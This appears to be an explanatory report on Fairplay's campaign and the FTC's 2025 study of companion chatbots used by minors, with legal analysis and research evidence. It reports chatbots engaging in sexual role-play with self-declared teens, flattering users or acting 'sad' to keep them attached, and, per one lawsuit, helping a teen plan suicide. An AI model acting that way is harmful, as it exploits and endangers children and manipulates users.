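# Josh Golin, Fairplay and the Federal Trade Commission's scrutiny of AI companion chatbots for minors

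## Who is Josh Golin, and what can the FTC do about companion chatbots?

Josh Golin is the executive director of Fairplay, a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children and against online products it considers harmful to them. Fairplay has recently targeted companion chatbots, which talk like a friend, confidant or partner. It wants companies to keep them away from minors until the companies can show that the chatbots are safe. In May 2025 Fairplay asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate Google's plan to offer its Gemini chatbot to children. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on their companion chatbots, though neither these orders nor Fairplay's request was a legal case against anyone.

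Golin joined Fairplay as an intern in 2003 and succeeded its founder, Susan Linn, as executive director in 2015, according to the group's *Staff* page. The FTC's *COPPA Rule Workshop Speaker Bios* (2019), prepared for a meeting on the agency's privacy rule for children, lists him under the group's former name, Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood. He has testified before Congress twice, according to Children and Screens' speaker profile, *Josh Golin*.

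The old name explains much of the group's approach. Fairplay has described itself as "the only organization dedicated to ending marketing to children", and it argues that this marketing and the screen time it encourages harm children's development. Its campaigns against chatbots and AI toys grew out of its earlier opposition to companies that make money from children's attention and data. Its campaign director, David Monahan, spent 15 years in the consumer protection division of the Massachusetts attorney general's office.

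Fairplay has long asked the FTC to act. In August 2023, it and the Center for Digital Democracy, another advocacy group, wrote to the agency about YouTube after Adalytics, an advertising analytics firm, published research indicating that Google was tracking viewers of "made for kids" videos and targeting ads at them. The groups called this an apparent breach of both the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13, and Google's 2019 settlement with the FTC. According to EPIC (2023), a privacy group that joined the letter, the advocates wanted fines, a ban on making money from minors' data, and "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of algorithms built with data the company should not have had. EPIC had reason to think such letters can work, because its own 2010 complaint about Google Buzz, a social networking service,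 led to the FTC's first consent decree with Google.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

Some companies build and market chatbots as companions. The best-known example is Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. The company was in bankruptcy by October 2026, when the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warned in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a sale of the company's business or assets could put users' privacy at risk.

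A general assistant can also end up serving as a companion. A child may ask Gemini or ChatGPT for help with fractions and then tell the same chatbot about a fight with a friend. When the FTC announced its orders, it observed that chatbots generally "communicate like a friend or confidant" and that children and teens may come to trust them and form relationships with them. In the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, the commissioners raised the privacy concern that a child who thinks of the chatbot as a confidant may tell it sensitive things, which the company may then sell or use in unexpected ways.

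The formal definition in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is broader still. It covers any program that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication" with a user, for example by offering emotional support, social or educational advice, or entertainment. Because the program only has to be capable of this, the definition applies even if the company does not advertise friendship and users do not seek it. Gemini easily meets this definition. In the email that told parents about the children's version, Google suggested using Gemini for homework and for making up "stories, songs, and poetry", according to The Record's *New Google program targeting children with AI chatbot may violate FTC privacy*. ChatGPT qualifies on the same grounds, and the makers of both products received orders.

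Few if any consumer chatbots seem to fall outside this definition. That breadth does little harm in a questionnaire, but a ban this broad would keep minors from using homework helpers as well as simulated boyfriends. California's SB 243, which the legislature passed in September 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). This definition sounds narrower, but it also depends on what a system is capable of, so a general assistant may well qualify.

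### From a study to a settlement

Anyone can report a company to the FTC, but the commissioners decide whether to follow up on a report or letter. They have several tools, which differ in what the agency needs before using them and in what they can make a company do.

**A Section 6(b) study** starts when the commissioners decide to learn more about a line of business. They do not need to suspect any particular company of breaking the law. For companion chatbots, they cited media reports that some companies had released products without adequately checking the risks to children. The FTC then sends each company a Section 6(b) order, which requires written answers about its business and conduct. In the chatbot study, each company had 45 days to send answers sworn to by one of its officials. A company may petition the FTC to limit or quash the order. If it fails to answer, the agency can go to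 court, and after a notice of default and a 30-day grace period, the company owes a penalty for every further day (FTC, 2025).

That penalty is for failing to respond. The FTC cannot use the study itself to establish that a company broke the law, fine it for what its chatbot told a child, or make it change the product. The public may not learn which company did what, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies on such matters, says that collecting the answers, writing them up and getting approval to publish often takes years, and that the usual result is a staff report with recommendations.

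It is less clear whether the FTC can use a company's answers against it. According to DLA Piper, the agency does not use them for law enforcement, though a study can inform the direction of later cases. But the commissioners' resolution for the chatbot study authorizes "any and all compulsory process available" and cites the parts of the FTC Act that deal with investigations as well as the part that deals with studies. Studies and enforcement may therefore be less separate than the law firm's summary suggests.

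In an **investigation**, the FTC looks for possible violations. A request like Fairplay's, news coverage or the agency's own research may prompt one, and nobody has to prove anything at this stage. To investigate unfair or deceptive practices, the staff use a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. The company can petition to quash this demand too, and if it refuses to comply, the FTC needs a court to compel it. An investigation cannot force the company to change its behavior, so the chatbot can stay on sale in the meantime.

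Investigations are also generally non-public until the FTC files a complaint, so advocates who ask for one may never find out whether it began. Sometimes an investigation is reported earlier. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) covers investigative demands that the agency sent in October 2026. These demands are separate from the chatbot study, which also includes OpenAI.

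To bring an enforcement action, the FTC's commissioners must have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. They can file a complaint within the agency, where an administrative law judge hears the case. The losing side can appeal to the full commission, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. Alternatively, the commissioners can ask a federal court directly for an injunction. Either route can end in an order requiring the company to stop.

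How much a company may have to pay depends heavily on which law the FTC invokes. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever the customer's age, but a first violation usually brings no civil penalty. Courts impose those penalties mainly on companies that break an existing order or a specific rule. The FTC can sometimes recover money for injured consumers after an administrative order, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. COPPA has its own rule, and a court can impose up to $53,088 for each violation, so the total grows quickly when a service has many children on it. Cognosphere, a game developer, agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million to settle COPPA allegations, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

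Many companies would rather settle with the FTC through a consent order than fight. A company that signs a consent agreement admits no liability, but it gives up its right to judicial review and accepts limits on its future conduct. The FTC ordinarily takes public comments for thirty days before making the order final. After that, each violation of the order exposes the company to a civil penalty, even if the original conduct did not. This is why the advocates' 2023 letter about YouTube relied on Google's earlier settlement as well as on a statute.

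The FTC cannot impose a consent order on a company that refuses to sign, and an order with one chatbot maker would not bind its competitors. To reach the whole industry under Section 5, the commission would have to write a rule. It would need reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and it would have to offer hearings with some cross-examination.

### Two users, one chatbot

Suppose a ten-year-old and a fifteen-year-old use the same companion chatbot. Both tell it about their parents' divorce. One evening it draws each of them into a sexual role-play.

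The first legal question about the ten-year-old is whether COPPA applies. It does if the service is directed to children under 13, and the FTC can decide that it is even if the terms of use forbid children. It also applies if a general-audience service has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's personal information. A false birth date can keep the company from having that knowledge. The law does not require companies to ask for a user's age, and a company that does ask in a neutral way may rely on the answer, according to the FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*. If the company later determines that the user is ten, its duties begin. Children tell chatbots things like what grade they are in, and the two sides in a real case would probably dispute whether such a remark gives the company actual knowledge.

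If COPPA does apply, the company must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent, meaning permission it has taken steps to check, before it collects the child's data. That data can include what the child wrote about the divorce, once the company combines it with a name or device identifier, for example. The parent can see the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. The company must keep the data secure and may retain it only as long as the original purpose requires. Amendments that most companies had to follow by April 22, 2026 also require separate consent before the company discloses the data to third parties, according to the law firm Finnegan.

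COPPA does not address the role-play. It gives parents control over data, and FTC staff say in the guide that Congress did not design it to shield children from particular kinds of content. A parent who gave valid consent would have no COPPA complaint about what the chatbot said.

COPPA does not protect a fifteen-year-old. Congress limited the law to children under 13 because it considered them particularly vulnerable to marketers and less able to understand the risks of giving out information. The company may therefore collect what a fifteen-year-old confides about a divorce without asking a parent. FTC staff think teens may deserve strong, more flexible protections, but only Congress can extend the statute. The House passed a bill on privacy and safety for children and teens in June 2026, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported that key senators already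 opposed it as too weak on large technology companies. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reported that a Senate committee had approved its own bill that August and that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

That leaves Section 5, which protects the ten-year-old as well. The FTC could argue deception, but it would have to prove that the company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it was material, meaning roughly that it mattered to people's choices. If the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for teens while its own tests showed the chatbot having sexual conversations with them, the case would look fairly strong. If the company had promised little, the FTC would have to rely on what it failed to mention.

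The other argument is unfairness, which does not require a false claim. The FTC would have to show that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. To prove injury, it would need evidence of how such conversations affect teens, and a disturbing transcript might not be enough. To show the injury was avoidable, the company would say that a fifteen-year-old can close the app and that parents can set controls. The FTC could reply that the product encourages trust and that parents do not see a private chat as it happens.

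Last, the benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury, and a lot depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If it challenges the chatbot as a whole, the company can count homework help and comfort as benefits, but it would have far fewer to cite if the FTC challenged only the decision to allow sexual role-play with minors. Even if the FTC won, the result for the fifteen-year-old would probably be an order governing the company's future conduct, with fines only if the company broke it.

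## What did Fairplay ask for before the FTC acted?

In letters sent in May 2025, Fairplay and its allies asked Meta to withdraw its AI companions from everyone under 18 and Google to suspend Gemini for children under 13. They asked the FTC only to investigate whether Google was breaking COPPA. That month Golin also publicly called on lawmakers to stop companies from releasing AI companions to children at all.

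### Gemini and parental consent

On April 28, 2025, Google emailed parents who use Family Link, its system for managing children's accounts, to say their children would soon be able to use Gemini. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025), the company asked parents to remind their children that Gemini "isn't human" and cannot feel emotions. According to The Record, Google also warned that children might see content their parents would not want them to see.

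Golin responded on May 2 in a statement from Fairplay (2025). He said "Shame on Google" for introducing "a new addictive technology". He accused Google and its rivals of being "in an arms race to get kids addicted to their AI companions" and asked lawmakers to ban companies from releasing such products to children. He did not mention the FTC or COPPA. He also treated Gemini as a companion, although Google was promoting it for homework, questions and stories. Much of the research on companions covers products sold for friendship or romance, and it may not apply to a homework helper.

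On May 21, after Google had begun the rollout, Fairplay, EPIC and dozens of other groups sent the FTC a letter, *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025). The groups had some reason to expect the agency to listen, because that same month its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that enforcing COPPA had been some of the agency's most valuable work.

COPPA requires companies to get verifiable parental consent again whenever they make a "material change" to practices the parent has already accepted. The groups argued that adding a chatbot was such a change. They quoted the email in which Google promised to tell parents when a child first used Gemini and explained how to turn access off. They read this as an opt-out, because a child could start chatting, and Google could start collecting data, before the parent had agreed.

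That argument looks strong if Google had no other consent to rely on. But parents must consent when they set up Family Link, and Google could say that this consent already covered Gemini. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had joined Fairplay in the letter to Meta, warned that such "blanket consent" could make the chatbot compliant with COPPA. A case would therefore probably depend on whether Gemini was a material change.

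The groups called it "a clear example" of one but gave little explanation. There is a decent argument for their view, since many parents set up accounts before Gemini existed, and a child may confide things to a chatbot that she would never type into a search box. Google could answer that these children were already putting questions to its search engine and voice assistant. By June 2026, Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* listed "other generative AI features" beside those services. That wording strengthens Google's argument for parents who sign up now, but much less for those who agreed before Google had such features.

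The groups also noted that an amended COPPA rule would take effect in June 2025 and require Google to tell parents more about how it used and shared a child's data. The FTC could enforce little of the amended rule at the time, because most companies had until April 2026 to comply.

Much of the letter was about dangers that COPPA does not cover. The groups wrote that a child may mistake a chatbot for a person, believe false information from it, or come to depend on it emotionally. Even if the FTC had accepted every legal point, Google could have complied by asking parents first and then offering children the same chatbot. By July 2026, Google's support page said that parents "must enable access" before a child under 13 can use Gemini. This is much closer to what the groups said COPPA required, though their letter may not have caused the change. Gemini is still available to children, which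 Fairplay had hoped to prevent.

In a companion letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, *Suspending Gemini Rollout Due to the AI Chatbot's Unaddressed, Significant Risks* (2025), the groups also asked Google to halt the rollout to under-13s. They told the FTC that the halt should last until Google produced research attesting to Gemini's "safety, legality, and fitness for children" and demonstrated sufficient safeguards. The signatories included Fairplay's founder, Susan Linn, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They objected that Google was leaving parents to teach children to check Gemini's answers and keep secrets from it, though the company understood the product far better than parents did. Google had said it would not train its AI on children's data, but the groups replied that it had not identified safeguards against other internal uses or against sharing the data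 with third parties.

One of their arguments was poor. They reported that Gemini, when asked about risks to children, listed many of the harms in their letter. But a chatbot can list risks for almost any product, so the answer is not evidence about Gemini itself.

In Fairplay's *Advocates, child development experts urge Google to halt Gemini AI rollout* (2025), Golin called on the FTC to act against Google if the rollout continued, because the company "admits" that Gemini "may not be safe for kids". This overstates Google's admission, since the company had only warned parents about mistakes and unsuitable content. Google declined to comment to The Record.

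### The letter to Meta

On May 7, two weeks before the Gemini letters, Fairplay (2025) and more than 80 other organizations wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They demanded that Meta immediately stop offering AI companions to anyone under 18. They also wanted it to remove bots that imitate a child or teen, whatever the user's age. The letter was not addressed to the FTC and started no legal process.

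The coalition relied mainly on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Journal reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's bots and found that they would discuss sex explicitly even with users who said they were minors. Some bots posed as minors, and adults could use them for sexual role-play. The Journal also reported that Meta had loosened its restrictions on sexual content to make the bots more engaging, despite warnings from its staff.

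The signatories ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the progressive consumer group Public Citizen. In Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025), Golin said AI companions "replace crucial human interaction and are unfit for kids", especially when they come from a company like Meta.

When another group, the American Parents Coalition, campaigned over the same reporting, a Meta spokesperson told Fox News that it "doesn't reflect how people actually experience these AIs" and that teens often used the AIs for homework or to learn new skills. The spokesperson added that Meta did not allow AIs to present as under 18 and prohibited sexually explicit conversations with teens. However, prohibiting such conversations does not guarantee that they are prevented, and the reporters had tested what the bots actually did.

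Fairplay was harder on Meta than on Google. It left open the possibility that Google could resume offering chatbots to minors if it did research and put safeguards in place. It told Meta that no promises about safety, parental controls or guardrails would be enough, because the company had shown that it could not be trusted with young users.

### Who should have to prove what?

The letters all argue that companies build companions to hold people's attention, that minors are more easily drawn in than adults, and that nobody has shown the products are safe for minors. They conclude that companies should have to prove this safety before offering the products, rather than leaving parents or regulators to prove harm afterwards.

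The claim about attention is fairly well supported for companion products. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) describes companies that make bots seem human and have them flatter users to create attachment. Ambrose (2026), a prominent opponent of bans, concedes part of the claim. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose's report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, criticizes companions that become "sad" or distant when a child doesn't log in.

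Ambrose thinks critics exaggerate the problem of flattery. He cites Anthropic research in which only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear. He also cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and argues from this that the trait shouldn't be banned. Fairplay could use the same finding, since a company competing for users has a motive to give them what they prefer. But the Gemini letters contain no evidence that Google designed the children's version to maximize attention, a point on which Fairplay had a much better case against Meta.

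There is direct evidence that young children are more easily drawn in. In the letter to Google, the groups cited research in which children aged 3 to 10 tended to treat internet-connected toys like people, and another study in which young children became attached to smart speakers. Those devices were far worse at conversation than current chatbots, so the tendency may well be stronger now.

The evidence about teens is less direct. The coalition that wrote to Meta cited studies of adults who had become dependent on companion chatbots and reasoned that minors would cope worse. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an expert named Erickson-Schroth argues that adolescents are especially vulnerable because their brains are at a sensitive stage and chatbots praise them readily. This is plausible, but researchers would have to compare teens and adults who use the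 same product to measure the difference.

In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teens had used a companion chatbot at least once, a figure that would include teens who tried one out of curiosity. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state, in which the psychologist Mitch Prinstein found that roughly two to four children in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with a human peer. These children may already struggle with their peers, and the survey cannot show whether chatbots make that better or worse.

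The same difficulty affects the largest recent study, in which Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, for 404 Media, that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. For example, a young person without a trusted adult might be lonelier and also more likely to confide in a chatbot. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so companions had not replaced friends for most of them. The study included adults and nobody under 15, so it provides no direct evidence about the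 children Google was inviting to use Gemini.

Researchers who follow people over time can at least see which change comes first. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review on an app company's website, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. This fits the "vicious cycle" that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has warned about, though a third factor could still cause both. Moen also describes short experiments in which a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Both results could be true if a chatbot eases loneliness for an evening but takes time away from friends over months.

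An experiment can come closer to showing cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the gap remained two weeks after they went back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also spent more time with other people, and some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

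About 84% of the participants mostly used AI for productivity, so the experiment did not test companion chatbots, and it did not focus on minors. Its results still give some support to Golin's worry about lost human contact, and they are relevant to Gemini. A child who takes every fractions question to a chatbot may ask a parent or classmate less often, even if she never treats the chatbot as a friend.

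It is easier to show that safety is unproven. In August 2026 Alexander Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots like these and cataloged 22 types of harm, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). They wrote that it remained unclear how often false answers, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users. That is equal reason to doubt claims that the products are safe and confident claims about how much damage they do.

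The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reached a similar view in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, yet the Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. GAO listed unproven effectiveness among the challenges and reported experts' warnings that some guardrails may not work. Its review supports Fairplay's position on teens who use a chatbot as a counselor, but it is less relevant to chatbots that help with homework or play fictional characters, because these are not presented as treatment.

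In *Gemini Under 13*, Common Sense Media found that the extra filters in the children's version of Gemini helped, but that it still shared content younger children were not ready for. The group recommended moderation and constant direct supervision. It had signed the letter to Meta, so it was not neutral, but its advice was milder than Fairplay's demand that Google stop.

Fairplay wants companions for minors to be treated more like medicines, which makers must show are safe and effective before selling them. Under Section 5, the FTC has to show that a product causes injury. Evidence alone cannot settle which side should bear the burden of proof, but Fairplay's case is strongest where the possible harm is severe and the company could run the tests. Megan Garcia, who supported the Meta letter, lost her 14-year-old son to suicide after he formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His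 case alone cannot establish the cause of such outcomes or how common they are, but few parents would accept waiting for a reliable estimate of the rate.

Virginia officials reasoned similarly. The Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) acknowledges that the science is still developing but recommends legislation anyway, partly because companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming that their chatbots are safe.

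In their letters, Fairplay and the other groups did not tell Google what research would be enough, how long it should last or which outcomes it should measure. Without such a standard, a pause until a product is proven safe could easily become permanent.

### The case against bans and age checks

Ambrose does not deny that chatbots can harm children. The report refers to documented legal cases of suicide and serious injury, and it supports rules that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services. But Ambrose objects that a ban also removes the benefits. A companion is available at any hour, and more than 122 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals. Ambrose adds that some young people ask chatbots about sexuality or health because they feel unable to ask anyone they know.

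Fairplay could reply that support is a benefit only if it is safe. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the overall risk to teens "Unacceptable" after tests of leading chatbots. That is a good reason not to advertise them as counselors, but it does not fully answer Ambrose, because a teen with no counselor nearby may be choosing between a flawed chatbot and no support.

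Another objection, from Ambrose, is that many bills, like the FTC's definition, cover general assistants as well as products designed to simulate relationships. The objection also applies to Golin's May 2 statement, which called for a ban on "AI companions" in response to a general assistant. But it is an argument for a narrower rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that chatbots, by default, answer minors in plain language and consistently identify themselves as non-human. A fifteen-year-old could still get help with an essay, but would not have a simulated boyfriend by default. This would address many of Fairplay's concerns about attachment, though not the concern that children will stop asking people for help.

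Ambrose also rejects the word "addiction", arguing that current research does not support it and that chatbots vary in a way cigarettes do not. Golin's phrase "addictive technology" is open to this criticism, but his argument does not need the word. A product can take up too much of a child's time or encourage an unhealthy attachment without meeting a medical definition of addiction.

Ambrose recommends better parental controls, because families differ and a feature that harms one child may help another. Fairplay argues that controls leave the harmful design in place. When Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert supervising parents if a teen discussed self-harm with its AI, a Fairplay attorney said in the group's *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026) that Meta should instead stop designing its chatbots for compulsive use. An alert arrives only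 after the conversation has become dangerous, and only if a parent has set up supervision, though it may well save a life.

The objection to age checks is harder for Fairplay to answer. To keep minors out, a company has to check everyone's age, including adults'. Ambrose points out that identity documents are intrusive, that some adults have none, and that people who want to stay anonymous would lose access to lawful speech. Courts might therefore find that a ban violates the First Amendment. Children may also get around the ban.

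Some of these drawbacks may be shrinking. By Ambrose's own account, OpenAI already estimates the ages of ChatGPT users from their behavior and account details, and adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version can correct the mistake with a selfie. Companies that already do this could use the same estimates to switch off companion features for likely minors. They would still misjudge some people's ages and would have to analyze every user's behavior.

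Ambrose prefers a "child flag", a setting that a parent turns on once per device and that apps and websites must then check. It would spare adults from proving their age and collect little new data. But the flag is optional, so children whose parents never turned it on would get the adult version.

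## What did the September 2025 orders demand, and how did Golin respond?

On September 10, 2025, less than four months after Fairplay's letter about Gemini, the FTC approved a study of companion chatbots. The next day it announced orders requiring seven companies to explain how they profit from these products, how they test them and what they do to protect minors. In two statements over the next seven weeks, Golin addressed companies' own promises rather than the orders, and both times he asked for binding rules.

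### The seven orders

According to the FTC, its commissioners voted 3-0 to send orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta but got its own order, perhaps because the agency told companies not to seek answers from separately incorporated subsidiaries.

Smaller companion apps such as PolyBuzz were not on the list, so the study leaves out at least one product that some minors seem to use intensely. Aura, which sells a parental monitoring app, found that adolescents wrote an average of 163 words per message to PolyBuzz, compared with about 13 per text message to family and friends, according to The Washington Times (2025).

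Companies had 45 days to reply, so one served on the day of the announcement would have had until October 26. Most answers had to go back to January 1, 2022, almost eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but questions about company rules, age restrictions and research had no starting date. The FTC also encouraged companies to discuss narrower searches with its staff, so the answers may cover less than the original questions did.

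The orders contain 23 numbered demands, many with several parts. For much of the information, the agency wanted separate figures for children, teens, all minors, adults aged 18 to 24 and people 25 or older.

The orders required companies to report each companion's monthly revenue by source and age group, and to explain any connection they had drawn between revenue and the time people spend chatting. Companies also had to hand over their plans for making chats longer or more frequent.

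The FTC asked for the median minutes of use per day, along with the 75th and 95th percentiles. The higher percentiles matter because the median can look harmless even when a small group spends hours with a chatbot. If teens' median use were ten minutes a day and the 95th percentile were three hours, about one teen in twenty would be chatting for three hours or more.

Companies that offer characters had to list every one, state whether the company or a user had created it, and explain how they judged its suitability for different ages. They had to rank the 100 most popular characters in each age group for each year and supply the system prompts (the standing instructions that shape how a character talks) for the top 25. Other questions covered how companies design and approve characters, and which design choices they had made to compete with rivals.

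The FTC also asked how companies had decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors, and how common these conversations were. The companies can count them directly, but outside estimates are weak. Aura reported that sexual or romantic role-play was the most common use of companions among the teens it tracked, at 36.4%, compared with 13.1% for homework help, according to The Washington Times. But these teens' families had a monitoring app, so they may not be typical.

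Each company had to describe how it tested a chatbot before release and before each major update, including which harms it looked for, what result it considered good enough and who approved the release. It had to do the same for its monitoring after release. It also had to list the safeguards it had considered and explain why it rejected any of them. These explanations could be the most revealing part of the study, since a company that had tested a safeguard and then dropped it would struggle to claim it was unaware of the problem. The FTC also demanded documents about concerns employees had raised.

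Companies had to describe how they check users' ages, which methods they had rejected, and what they do when a user's messages suggest that they are a minor. The FTC also asked how many complaints indicated that a user might be under 13. These answers are relevant to whether a company had "actual knowledge" under COPPA, because a company that had received thousands of such complaints might struggle to argue that it didn't know it had users under 13.

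In its announcement, the FTC listed COPPA compliance among its interests, but none of the 23 demands names COPPA or covers parental consent. The closest demands required companies to state what data they collect from conversations and what they infer about users, why they keep this information and for how long, who can see it, and which third parties receive or buy it. Companies also had to explain whether parents can have a minor's data deleted.

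### What prompted the study

Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that she had encouraged the agency to study minors' use of companion chatbots, and cited two of her speeches. The first, on April 22, came six days before Google emailed parents about Gemini and a month before Fairplay wrote to the FTC. In the second, at an FTC workshop in June, she called for Section 6(b) orders and a public report, according to Wiley Connect's *FTC Reviews Its Approach to Kids' Online Activity*.

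So Fairplay did not give Holyoak the idea. Its letter may have added to the pressure on the agency, but the commissioners did not mention it in their resolution or in the statements they published with the orders. In the resolution, the FTC relied on media reports and gave two examples of possible harm: chatbots could instruct children in violent or illegal acts, or draw minors into obscene role-play.

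Holyoak cited some of the same reporting that Fairplay had used, including the Wall Street Journal's investigation of Meta, which was the main evidence in the coalition's letter to Mark Zuckerberg. She also cited a Washington Post article about teens "sexting" with AI. She was troubled by reports that employees had warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users, which probably explains why the orders ask about employees' concerns.

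On August 14, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Smalley's *FTC opens inquiry into how AI chatbots impact child safety, privacy* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death.

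By September 4, Bloomberg had reported that the FTC planned to review chatbot risks (Schiff and Padilla, 2025, *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*). Companies were already making changes. In early September, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and inappropriate romance with teens, and OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teen's (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, Associated Press).

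### What the three commissioners wanted

President Trump had removed the commission's two Democrats earlier in the year, as Lennett (2025) explained in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The three remaining members voted unanimously for the study, though their emphases differed.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave only a short comment in the press release. He called protecting children online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC", and in the same sentence said the same of fostering innovation. He wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, and he did not mention enforcement. Platformer's *Are Republicans changing their minds about AI safety?* described this as an attempt to straddle the administration's conflicting positions, and pointed out that Ferguson had not explained what would happen if the two goals conflicted. They easily could, because a rule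 that kept minors away from companions would reduce companies' user numbers, and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing unnecessary regulation.

Holyoak began with that plan and said the FTC was committed to letting AI "develop and reach its potential". She was more specific than Ferguson about the dangers and about what the agency hoped to learn, such as how long each age group spends with companions and how common sexual conversations with minors are. She mentioned enforcement once, saying in general terms that studies can inform it.

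Mark Meador came closest to threatening the companies. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) opened with Adam Raine's death, then discussed the reports about sexual conversations and Meta's guidelines. He too quoted the AI Action Plan, but for its admission that even developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. He used this as a reason to find out whether chatbots were behaving as the reports alleged, and why.

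Meador, the commissioner keenest on enforcement, wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer protection law. He said the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if the facts showed a violation, but he expected those facts to come from "subsequent and appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries", if these were warranted. He was asking for less than Fairplay, which wants companies to prove safety first.

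In the orders, the FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It did, however, use the heading "Nature and Scope of Investigation" in its resolution, and the Washington Times reported that the agency had "opened an investigation".

### Golin on teen versions and voluntary pledges

Ortutay, Smalley, Lennett and The Washington Times do not mention Golin in their reports on the orders. His comments on September 16, five days after the orders were announced, were about OpenAI's plan for a version of ChatGPT for users under 18, with new parental controls.

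"Just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe for teens," Golin said in a statement from Fairplay (2025). He argued that OpenAI should not target ChatGPT at minors until it was proven safe for them. He objected that the company had said nothing about collecting less of teens' data or making the chatbot less human-like, and that it was still relying on parents to manage the risks.

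Those objections concern the product's design, and better parental controls would not resolve them. A fifteen-year-old whose account was linked to a parent's could still come to treat ChatGPT as a confidant. But Golin did not address what teens would lose if they could no longer use it for schoolwork.

Golin also called OpenAI's announcement "a cynical attempt" to undermine a Senate hearing on chatbots that same day and to stall legislation. The timing gives this some support, but OpenAI had announced its plan for linked parental accounts earlier in the month, soon after the Raine lawsuit, so it had other reasons to act. Golin offered no direct evidence of the company's motive. He wanted regulation that would stop companies from running "a vast, uncontrolled experiment on kids".

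Golin was warmer about Character.AI. On October 29, after the company pledged to stop minors from using its chatbots, he called the announcement "promising" in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI's Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025). He credited Megan Garcia and other parents with the change, but still wanted to know how the company would determine users' ages and what it would offer teens instead.

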